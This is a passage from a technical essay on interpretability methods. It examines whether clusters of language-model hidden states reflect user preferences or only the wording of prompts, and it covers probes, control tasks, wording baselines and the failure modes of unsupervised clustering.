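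*L*_c = Σᵢ≠ⱼ |*ωᵢ*ᵀ*ωⱼ*|

Suppose 100 users share five experts. If everyone relies on the same expert, each ordered pair of users adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 9,900. If everyone spreads their weight evenly over the experts, the penalty is 1,980. If the users split into five groups of 20, each with its own expert, it is 1,900, the lowest possible value. (PROPER's router never gives an expert a weight of exactly 0 or 1, but the order of the three cases stays the same.) The penalty favours equal groups, one per expert, regardless of the users' preferences. Preferences can still affect which users are grouped together, because training also rewards the model for predicting each user's responses.

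Zhang and colleagues averaged each user's embeddings over the layers and plotted them with t-SNE, using LaMP users outside a 100-person test set. They grouped these users into five clusters by average expert weights and coloured each point by cluster. The colours matched the positions on the plot, which they interpreted as a clear correlation between user embeddings and expert weights.

However, the router computes those weights partly from the same embeddings, so users with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights by construction. The match would appear even if the groups had nothing to do with preference. The test is circular because both the points and their colours come from the trained model. Colouring users by something from outside the model, such as the film tag each user assigns most often, would make the plot much better evidence about preferences.

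On film tagging, PROPER's group stage reached an accuracy of 0.701, compared with 0.659 when the router saw only the text, so information about the user helped. Removing the penalty that pushes users apart lowered accuracy to 0.686. On tweet paraphrasing, removing it raised one measure of overlap with the user's real tweets from 0.527 to 0.564 and lowered another from 0.481 to 0.472. The penalty therefore had a small benefit on film tagging but no clear benefit on tweet paraphrasing.

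### Users with preset preferences

Dai, Feng and You (2025), in *PersonalizedRouter*, built a system that chooses which of ten language models should answer a user's query. They simulated most of their users, so they knew the preferences in advance. In one set-up, each user values an answer by

reward = *α* × performance − *β* × cost

The nine users in the main experiment range from one who cares mostly about cost (*α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8) to one who ignores it (*α* = 1, *β* = 0). In a second set-up, a language model plays a described person and picks the best answer. The people described include a maths enthusiast who likes step-by-step explanations and an engineer who likes simple, direct answers.

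A graph neural network learns the user embeddings by passing information along links between users, tasks, queries and models. Each user starts with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that user's coordinate and a 0 everywhere else, so any two users start √2 apart, however similar their preferences. Training can bring similar users together, but the input already identifies each user.

Dai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of ten users whose preferences they had set far apart, so the embeddings would be expected to separate. That separation can confirm that the system distinguishes the users, but the plot can't reveal preference groups because each user was given different preferences. A plot of many users with intermediate preferences might look quite different. In a larger experiment, they varied *α* in steps of 0.001 across 1,000 users, and embeddings that tracked such small steps would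 probably form a continuous band.

Users can split into distinct groups by choice even when their preferences vary continuously. Suppose one language model has a performance of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and another has a performance of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. With *β* = 1 − *α*, users with *α* above 0.7 get a higher reward from the first model, and users below 0.7 get a higher reward from the second. Users at 0.2 and 0.6 then choose the same model, while users at 0.6 and 0.8 choose different ones despite having more similar preferences. Colouring the users by their choices would show two groups, even with no gap in the underlying preferences.

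Dai and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who picked their favourite among ten answers to each of 80 queries. The system predicted these picks with 0.438 accuracy, compared with 0.413 for the best alternative and 0.1 for guessing. Plotting the embeddings of these 40 people, coloured by the kind of answer they tended to pick, would test for preference groups more directly than any plot of simulated users.

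### Profiles trained to predict purchases

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of real people who had reviewed products on Amazon or places on Google. Its method, BLUE, trains a small language model to write a short profile of each user, which a separate embedding model turns into a vector. The language model receives a higher reward when this vector is close to the next item in the user's history and far from other items.

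The reward also compares users with one another. With *s* for the cosine similarity between a user's vector and the item that user chose next, and *sⱼ* for the similarity between the same item and another user *j* in the training batch, this part of the reward is

log [exp(*s*/0.07) / (exp(*s*/0.07) + Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/0.07))]

In a batch with only Ruth and Tom, if their profiles led to identical vectors, Ruth's next item would be equally close to both, and this term would be log ½, or −0.69. If the vectors moved apart until the item's similarity to Ruth's vector was 0.2 higher than to Tom's, the term would rise to −0.06, close to its maximum of 0. The training therefore rewards profiles that distinguish one user from another, even if both want similar things. The other part of the reward pulls each user towards the items they buy, so users who buy similar items can still end up close together.

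Tan and colleagues made t-SNE plots of users based on profiles from BLUE and four other methods. The overall layouts were similar, but they describe BLUE's clusters as tighter and more clearly separated, and suggest that its embeddings reflect preferences better. In discussing the plots, they give no separation score and don't define the groups. They also rely on cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters, which t-SNE does not reliably preserve.

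The embedding model was the same throughout this comparison, so all the differences between the plots come from the text of the profiles. If a profile writer described every cyclist in the same stock phrases, cyclists would appear closer together on the plot even if their profiles contained no more information about what they like. Since all five methods describe the same users, a fairer comparison would compute silhouette scores on the full vectors, with labels such as the product category in which each user shops most.

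The predictions are stronger evidence than the plots. For each of 1,252 people in the book test set, the system ranked the true next item among 99 random ones. With recent history and a BLUE profile, it placed the true item in the top ten for 51.6 percent of people, compared with 44.2 percent when an untrained model wrote the profile. When the profile model was trained without the part of the reward that compares users, the figure was 46.4 percent. Distinguishing users from one another therefore helped predict their choices. But this result concerns individuals, and would be just as possible if users formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

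### One user in several places

These plots all show each user as a single point, which hides how much that user's requests vary. *MoF* (2026) reports that one user's history often spans several regions, so a user's average may often match none of their requests, as Ruth's does.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found similar variation in the personalities that language models express. It examined how neurons linked to personality traits respond in different situations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. After PCA, the largest distance between activations for different situations within one personality domain was of the same order of magnitude as the distance between distinct personalities.

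But the comparison uses the largest distance, which overstates typical variation. If 20 situations are normally distributed along one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, the two most extreme are about 3.7 apart on average, while two picked at random are only 1.1 apart. Two personalities whose centres were 3.7 apart would be easy to distinguish, because a cut halfway between them would classify about 97 percent of situations correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that personalities overlap, though it is a good reason to plot each user's conversations separately before averaging them.

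### Checking training and suggesting hypotheses

A plot is a quick way for developers to check whether training user embeddings worked. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the distribution of expert weights with a new router and a penalty, the weights formed five distinct peaks with little overlap. With an ordinary router and no penalty, the distributions overlapped heavily. This comparison is good evidence that the new router and the penalty worked as designed. A plot can also reveal a failure, such as all the embeddings collapsing to one point, which would leave the router unable to treat users differently.

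Simulated users allow a stricter check because the developer knows how the users should be arranged. In Dai and colleagues' cost experiment, preferences vary along a single scale, so the user with *α* = 0.5 should lie between the users with 0.4 and 0.6. PCA suits this check better than t-SNE, which can put points along a line out of order.

With real users, a plot can suggest groups that nobody had thought to look for. For example, one user in Tan and colleagues' data had bought mostly cycling gear, including helmets and mirrors. A clump of such users might suggest that cyclists prefer safety equipment even outside cycling. To test this, a researcher could define the clump using one set of users and assign new users to it based on their earlier purchases. If the idea is right, the new members should later buy more non-cycling safety equipment than other users who buy equally often.

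## Do the clusters reflect preferences or only the wording of the prompt?

Different texts produce different hidden states, so users who write differently will be separated even if the model doesn't encode what they want. Users vary in topic, vocabulary, dialect, message length and punctuation, and their prompt templates can vary too. If a phone app and a website each put their own standard text before every message, and people who want short answers mostly use the app while the rest use the website, that text alone can produce two clusters. Testing on held-out users doesn't solve this problem, because their prompts contain the same kinds of cues.

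Distinguishing preference from wording requires cases where users who write alike don't share a preference, and users who share one write differently. If the model represents the preference, something in the hidden states should group Ruth with Tom despite their different styles and separate Tom from Kemal even though they write similarly. Chen and colleagues' dashboard study could not test this, because the wording of its conversations was meant to reveal the label.

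### The dashboard study

Chen and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that shows people, in real time, what it assumes about them. They needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable human conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, averaging 7.5 turns each. In the gender prompt, they named the user's gender and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." In the age prompt, they asked for a topic or way of talking that reflected the user's age, and they allowed the user to state it outright. For about a third of the education conversations, they suggested in the prompt that the user might mention a diploma or degree.

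To read the attributes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation. They then trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B's hidden state at the last token of that message. In the best layer for each attribute, accuracy on held-out conversations was between 0.94 and 0.98.

Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes did more than pick up the raw text. But the added message is the same in every conversation, and in the lowest layers its last token contains little information about the earlier text, so accuracy would rise with depth even if that token received only a rough count of each word the user had used.

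The label checks suggest another reason for caution. When GPT-4 classified the user's age group from the conversations, it matched the assigned label in 88 percent of cases, and most of its disagreements were between neighbouring groups. The probes matched the label in 98 percent of cases. One plausible explanation is that the generating models portrayed each group in consistent ways, which a classifier could learn from thousands of examples but GPT-4, without that training, could not recognise.

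### Floors, ceilings and headroom

In October 2026, Garg measured how much of these accuracies a classifier could reach without the language model. The method compares a probe's score with two reference points. Let *T* be the quantity to predict, *I* the full input and *O* some restricted description of it. The *floor* is the share of the variance in *T* that the best possible predictor could explain from *O*. The *ceiling* is the share it could explain from *I*, and the *headroom* is the difference between them:

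floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

headroom = ceiling − floor

A normalized score then gives the part of the headroom that the probe recovers:

*U*_H = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and a score of 1 means it recovers everything the input could reveal. For categories such as gender, accuracy replaces explained variance.

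For the dashboard conversations, *O* consisted of counts of single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, weighted so that rare ones counted for more. These counts preserve most of what is in the text. The floor therefore measures what a simple classifier can learn from a few thousand labelled conversations, not what the text contains. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive score. For gender, the floor was 0.92:

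*U*_H = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

The paper reports a normalized score of 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures. The floor's 95 percent interval is 0.89 to 0.94, and the score falls from 0.45 to 0 as the floor rises across that interval. The normalized score is unstable because the floor is so close to perfect accuracy, so Garg relies on the raw accuracies instead.

| Attribute | Chance | Wording floor (95 percent interval) | Reading probe | Floor trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
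|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy falls within the interval for the floor, which is the wording classifier's accuracy. The comparison may slightly favour the probes, because Chen and colleagues chose the best layer and reported its accuracy on the same conversations, while Garg chose the wording classifier using separate data. The floor was about as high when the classifier saw only the user's turns, so the cues don't depend on the chatbot's replies.

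The last column shows the wording classifier's accuracy when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. Garg concludes from the drop in accuracy that the classifier relied partly on the generating model's style. That fits socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.97, and to some extent age, where it reached 0.93. It fits gender poorly, because the classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached only 0.77, almost the same as the one trained on GPT-3.5's. Llama-2-Chat's conversations may reveal gender less often, or there may have been too few of them to learn from. On these conversations, a probe could beat the wording classifier's accuracy for gender by up to 0.23, but the published probe accuracies combine conversations from both models.

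As Garg concludes, the accuracies do not show whether the language model has a user model. A probe could reach 0.98 on a model that had formed a detailed picture of its users or on one that had only registered their words. Distinguishing the two would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

The same method can give a clear positive result. Garg trained a wording classifier on true and false comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish-to-English translations, where it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Published probes trained and tested on the same data scored 0.97, for a normalized score of 0.94. The change of subject did not hurt the probes, even though it made the wording cues useless.

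Probes have also outperformed word counts in other studies, especially when the label depends on how words combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method based on hidden states distinguished positive from negative sentiment with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts (guessing gives 0.5). Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on datasets unlike the synthetic one used for training. Kemal's remark that he likes to check things for himself is probably more like sentiment than like a stated age, so it is reasonable to look for information about preferences that hidden states capture and word counts miss.

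Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier is informative only if the classifier is strong. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxic language improved from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. A study with 200 labelled users will have a weak word-count classifier, and a probe's lead over it may shrink as more labels are added.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the number of characters in the prompt. That baseline would be worth running in any study of which users want short answers, since people who write short prompts may also like short replies.

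### Steering and real users as replies

The wording floor concerns only how well a probe predicts, so a probe can fall below it and still supply a direction that changes the model's answers. Chen and colleagues changed the answers by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden states and can't be done with word counts. Their success rates of 93 to 100 percent came from control probes, a second set trained on the last token of the user's message. The control probes read attributes with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96, lower than the reading probes, and all four fell below the wording floor. But their directions steered better than those of the reading probes, which succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of cases.

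The meaning of the directions is less clear. The probes were trained to recognize older adults from conversations that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated with simulated users. The resulting direction might represent age, or it might represent topics that the two models associate with age, such as retirement and medication. Shifting the hidden states along either kind of direction could produce answers that GPT-4 would match to an older person, so a match would not show which one the direction represents.

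Some effects look broader than a change of topic. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. This is a single anecdote, but it is hard to explain if the model represents socioeconomic status only as a set of words about money.

Steering shows that the model responds to these directions, but not that it infers the attribute from ordinary conversations without obvious cues.

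A test on real people comes closer to showing that the probes detect more than wording. Chen and colleagues took 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known, put five comments by each into a prompt, and applied the gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for men and women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached 0.70. The study lacks a wording classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments. If that classifier scored 0.60, the reading probe's higher accuracy would be strong evidence that it uses information beyond the wording, but a score of 0.85 would remove that evidence.

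The live trial of the dashboard is weaker evidence than it looks. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have averaged at least 82 percent.

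None of these tests concerned preferences. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man in the trial while the dashboard showed him as female. The displayed attribute matched the suggestions but not what he wanted.

### Checks on the probe and the model

Researchers often retrain a probe on shuffled labels and report that its accuracy falls to chance. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread*, a study of whether language models can tell human-written from AI-written German texts, shuffling the labels only among texts derived from the same original. This test is good for finding errors such as test data leaking into training, but it can't show whether a probe relies on wording. Shuffling breaks the link between label and wording along with every other link, so even a probe that only counts capital letters would fall to chance.

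A *control task* tests whether a probe could have succeeded by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict that instead. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and remember its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

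| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at grammar, but the neural network can memorize almost anything, so its 97.3 is weaker evidence about ELMo.

A control that assigns random labels to words can be adapted to a study of users by assigning the labels to people. Suppose a probe predicts preference groups with an accuracy of 0.95 on new conversations from users it was trained on. The researcher then randomly assigns each user one of two labels, applies it to all of that user's conversations, and trains a new probe. If the new probe reaches 0.90 on the same test, most of the original accuracy could have come from identifying individual users and memorizing their labels.

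Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task is rather trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. That matters less in a study of users, where high control accuracy would be informative because it would mean that the hidden states identify individuals.

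Selectivity can't rule out the wording confound either. A probe that relies on message length doesn't memorize individual users, so it would easily pass the control task.

Another check replaces the model with a copy whose weights are random. Its hidden states still depend on the text, so any clusters it produces come from the prompts and the architecture, not from anything the model learned. Such baselines can score almost as well as trained models. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had untrained layers on top. A linear probe on it labelled parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 percent for ELMo's two trained layers. But the probe on the second trained layer relied much less on recognizing particular words, with a selectivity of 31.4 compared with 20.6 for the untrained version. A trained model that scores only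 slightly higher than its random copy may therefore still represent users in a more general way.

Researchers can also compare models with different amounts of training. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) predicted the gender and age of people who had written product reviews and social media posts. They used models similar to RoBERTa, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Averaged over their tasks, the F1 score rose with every increase in training data, by about 13 points in total. The posts and labels were the same for every model, so the improvement must come from the models, though the smallest model also had fewer layers. This is good evidence that training makes author attributes easier to decode, but it doesn't show whether the best model predicts them better than a classifier that uses only word counts.

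Scores in the same study depended heavily on the texts. With the same model, the F1 score for gender was about 81 percent on Facebook posts by public figures and 57 percent on posts by members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that formal writing reveals less about its author. A low score on formal posts would be weak evidence that the model encodes little about gender.

### Checks on the text

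Researchers who study authorship have long had to separate style from topic, because a system trained to recognize an author may only learn which topics that author usually writes about. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) addresses this by training on sets of three texts. Two are by one author, and the third is by someone else but resembles the first in content. The system has to place the two texts by the same author closer together.

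*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes this training on posts from 100 Reddit forums. The first and third texts came from the same conversation and the second from a different one, so a system that relied on topic would wrongly match the first with the third. The resulting vectors represented style more independently of content than vectors trained on texts matched only by forum or not matched at all.

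A study of preferences could borrow this design. Take Ruth's question about paint, a question from Tom about floor tiles, and Joan's question about paint. Ruth and Tom both want a bare number, while Ruth and Joan share a topic and a style. Ruth's hidden state would almost certainly be closer to Joan's than to Tom's, because topic and style have large effects on hidden states. The researcher would therefore train a projection on triples from some users and test it on triples from other users. If it placed the users with the same preference closer together in clearly more than half of the new triples, wording would be an unlikely explanation, because the users with the same preference are the ones whose questions are worded less alike.

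Matching by topic alone would not be enough. Authorship researchers remove topic to keep style, but style is a confound when the target is a preference. If the third text came from Kemal instead of Joan, a projection could pass by grouping the polite writers or the casual ones, depending on who the other two were.

Paraphrasing controls for style directly. A language model that isn't given the labels rewrites every message in the same plain style, and the model under study receives only the rewritten versions. Tom's fragments and Joan's full sentences then look alike, so any remaining difference between their hidden states can't come from capital letters or punctuation. The rewriting can remove relevant content, for example by treating Kemal's remark about checking things as small talk and dropping it. It can also leave cues that a reader wouldn't notice.

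Laubrock's texts illustrate the second risk. In one set, AI models wrote chat messages on the same topics as students' messages. Some AI messages imitated a particular student's style, and some were revised further after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. Laubrock also cut every message to its first 25 words, because human and AI messages differed in length. Word-based classifiers still separated human from AI texts well across the study's German material. Anyone who paraphrases user messages should therefore rerun the wording baseline on the paraphrases. If it still predicts the preference group well, the paraphrasing hasn't removed the confound.

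The most direct control is to give users with different preferences the same words. The prompts still have to differ in some way, but the difference can be one that word counts miss. Suppose the prompt lists eight earlier questions, each with a short and a long answer labelled A and B, followed by the letter the user chose. Then comes the question about paint. Tom always chose the short answer and Kemal the long one. If the short answer is A in exactly four of the eight cases, both records contain four choices of A and four of B:

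| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Tom's choice | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Kemal's choice | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | A |

The two prompts contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that counts words can only guess. Predicting the preference requires connecting each letter with the length of the answer it refers to. The questions and the order of the letters should vary between pairs of users so that a more flexible classifier can't memorize a pattern. A probe that clearly beat 50 percent on new users would then be good evidence of added information. Records like these are artificial, though, and a model that can infer a preference from eight explicit choices may still fail to infer one from an ordinary conversation.

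## If no clusters appear, does the model lack the information?

Suppose a researcher plots the hidden states for many pairs of records like Tom's and Kemal's and sees a single cloud with the two preferences thoroughly mixed. The model almost certainly still has information about who wants what. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common assumptions about how a transformer is built and trained, different prompts give different last-token states with probability 1. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two prompts with the same state. Tom's and Kemal's prompts differ, so in principle their choices can be recovered from their hidden states, although *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hard part is doing this efficiently.

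For practical purposes, the information is available if a simple classifier, trained on a realistic number of users, can predict the preference from the hidden states. A plot without clusters is weak evidence that such a classifier would fail.

### A clear difference that a plot can miss

Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates and users form two equally large preference groups. Within each group, every coordinate follows an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The group averages are 4 apart along one direction and identical in all others. The best linear classifier cuts halfway between the averages, two standard deviations from each, and puts 97.7 percent of users on the correct side.

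As in the earlier silhouette example with 4,096 coordinates, the distances between users barely reflect this. Two users from the same group differ by noise in all 1,000 coordinates, and two users from different groups differ by the same noise plus the gap:

typical distance within a group = √(2 × 1,000) = 44.72

typical distance between groups = √(2 × 1,000 + 4²) = 44.90

Users with different preferences are on average only 0.4 percent farther apart than users with the same preference, and the silhouette is about 0.004. The gap is 0.18, while the distance between two users varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1, more than five times as much. t-SNE and UMAP build their neighbour graphs from these distances, so users with different preferences will often be neighbours.

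PCA does better at first, because the variance along the group direction is 1 + 4²/4 = 5, compared with 1 in every other direction. With enough users, the first principal component lies close to the group direction, but with fewer than about 60, chance variation would hide it. If users also ask about different topics, which vary along three other directions with a variance of 9 each, those directions become the first three principal components, and a two-dimensional plot misses the preference groups. The best linear classifier is still right 97.7 percent of the time, because the topic directions are at right angles to the one it uses.

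Trained networks can produce the same pattern. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard feature about 5 percent.

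The inputs formed two clean clusters by the easy feature on the first two principal components, with little trace of the hard feature. But the network still relied on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along that feature's direction, the network's answer about it flipped, while its answer about the easy feature stayed the same.

The preference in Tom's and Kemal's records is much like the hard feature, because no single letter reveals it. Topic and vocabulary are more like the easy feature, so they may well dominate a plot even if the model has inferred the preference. But the bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. These networks were also far smaller than current language models, and the researchers had trained them to output the features directly.

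### Preferences that vary by degree

Users who differ only by degree may form no clusters even if the model represents their preferences well. Suppose the example had no separate groups, and users' preferred answer length followed a bell curve that spread them along the same direction with a standard deviation of 2. The variance there would still be 1 + 4 = 5, but there would be no gap. A linear regression could still predict preferred length with a correlation of 2/√5, or 0.89. If the researcher split users at the median into "short" and "long", the best linear classifier would be only 85 percent accurate, because many users lie close to the cut.

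The absence of clusters then correctly reflects how people vary, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has encoded their preferences. Political views may be an example. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which political perspective corresponded to approximately linear directions in a model's hidden states.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to detect a model's own preferences, rather than a user's. The probes already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, and the correlation rose smoothly to a plateau in the middle and late layers. However, their direction stabilized only from about layer 26. A researcher who applied a direction found at one layer to a much earlier layer could therefore miss a signal that a probe trained at that earlier layer would detect.

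### The wrong layer, token or moment

The difference between groups may be small at the layer a researcher happens to plot. Yan and colleagues found that, at specific layers, the effect of a user cue on the hidden state tracked the strength of personalization. The next section examines this finding.

The preference may also not exist in usable form until a question makes it relevant. *IP-Dialog* (2025) defines implicit personalization as a process that starts by inferring the user attributes that matter for the current question. Suppose Kemal remarks that he likes to check things for himself and asks about paint two turns later. His question can't change the states the model already computed for his remark. The model may connect the remark with showing a calculation only at tokens after the question. A researcher who reads the state at the last token of Kemal's history, before the question,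 could find nothing even though the model later makes the connection.

The end of the prompt can also be too early to read the hidden state. *NextQuill* (2025) treats only some tokens of an answer as driven by preference, and identifies them by comparing the model's predictions with and without the user's history. Tom's and Kemal's answers might both start with the same number of litres, with the preference affecting the output only after that number, where Tom's answer stops and Kemal's continues with the calculation. For a fair test at that position, the researcher can supply the same opening words for both answers and read the hidden state where those words end.

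### When clustering finds a different feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of failure directly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, which studied methods for detecting, without labels, whether a model knows that a statement is true. They turned each question into two prompts, one ending in each possible answer, and removed the average effect of the answer words from the hidden states. They then sorted the questions into two classes in three ways. The first used k-means to cluster the differences between paired states. The second used PCA to split those differences by the sign of the first principal component. The third was contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method by Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe to give the two prompts confident probabilities that add up to 1.

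For film reviews read by Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the resulting classes matched positive and negative sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods fell to about 50 percent accuracy on sentiment. K-means and PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and CCS did the same from many of its 50 random starting points. The PCA plot still showed a fainter grouping by sentiment, so the hidden states still contained that information.

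The methods also failed with a more natural distraction. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, they predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a study of users, the standard text of a phone app and a website could have the same effect as the two added words.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the CCS objective can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe gets the best possible score if it gives the paired prompts probabilities of 1 and 0 when the feature is present and 0 and 1 when it is absent. The feature the method finds therefore depends on the data, the model and the training procedure.

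Logistic regression, a classifier trained with labels, was used to check whether the intended information was available. With the model T5-11B, the classifier could sort texts by topic even though every unsupervised method was near chance. However, the reported accuracy is on the training data, where it can be high even for random labels.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, because they trained on 70 percent of the data and tested on the rest. They also removed much of the effect of the dominant feature by averaging the two hidden states in each pair, clustering these averages, and standardizing each cluster separately. The table shows accuracy on sentiment in Mistral-7B.

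| Added to the prompt | Method | Without remedy | With remedy | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With random words, a classifier trained on labels reached 0.94 on new reviews, while the first principal component did no better than guessing. This is direct evidence that a dominant feature can hide information that is easy to decode. But Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they could not reproduce the earlier topic-classification result in any of three models.

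Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they added a professor's opinion to maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even with a prompt about factual correctness. The remedy from Laurito and colleagues did not appreciably improve results on the maths problems with a professor's opinion.

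Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the result. A researcher who clusters users without preference labels could miss such a failure for the same reason.

### What would make a null result informative

Failing to find clusters is informative only if the method would have found them had they existed. A researcher can check this by picking half of the users at random, adding the same vector of length 4 to their hidden states, and rerunning the whole analysis. If these planted groups don't appear either, the original result is very weak evidence that there are no clusters. Repeating the test with shorter and longer vectors gives the smallest difference that the method reliably detects.

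The direction of the vector matters as well as its length. In the worked example, a cut sorts 97.7 percent of users correctly when the gap of 4 lies along a low-variance direction. It would sort only 75 percent correctly if the same gap lay along a topic direction with a standard deviation of 3. The researcher should therefore plant differences in several directions, including high-variance ones.

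Adding a vector to the hidden states doesn't test the choice of layer or token. To test that, the researcher has to put the difference in the text, for example by adding "I prefer short answers" to a random half of the prompts, and can then try weaker hints. Farquhar and colleagues similarly varied how often Alice repeated her opinion. In two models, one statement was enough for the unsupervised methods to pick up her opinion, while a third model, trained to follow instructions, needed more. A method that detects an explicit request may still miss Kemal's remark, so a report of a null result should include the weakest cue the method detected.

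A probe should also fail on held-out users before we conclude that the model lacks the information, and it needs enough training users for that failure to be good evidence. In the worked example without topics, a simple probe projects users onto the line between the two group averages in its training data. With few training users, noise in the 1,000 coordinates tilts that line away from the true direction. The table gives the probe's approximate accuracy on new users.

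| Users in training | Averages 4 apart | Averages 1.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79 percent | 55 percent |
| 200 | 91 percent | 59 percent |
| 1,000 | 96 percent | 67 percent |
| 5,000 | 97 percent | 74 percent |
| Best possible | 98 percent | 77 percent |

Suppose a probe trained on 200 users classifies 50 of 100 new users correctly. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy is about 40 to 60 percent. This result rules out group averages 4 standard deviations apart, but not averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. With a gap of 1.5, the best linear classifier could sort 77 percent of users correctly.

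The probe should also fail at several layers, and at tokens both before and after the question. A success at only one of many layers needs confirmation on other users. Even if the probe fails everywhere, the preference may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Finally, the prompts themselves may not reveal the preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) invented a person who likes poems about the sun and built pairs in which the preferred poem always mentioned it. The model was asked only which poem was better, and the paper's method did no better than guessing because nothing in the task revealed this taste. A study of users can check for this problem with a wording baseline and with people who read the same prompts. If neither can predict who wants short answers, the null result may reflect the prompts and not the model. If either can, but the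 probe fails at every layer despite detecting planted differences, the text contained the preference, but it was probably not linearly readable in the model at the places tested.

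## Does the model use the group information when it answers?

A probe can show that hidden states differ between users who want short answers and users who want answers that show the steps. Researchers test whether the model uses that difference by editing the hidden states and checking how the answer changes.

### Why decodable information can go unused

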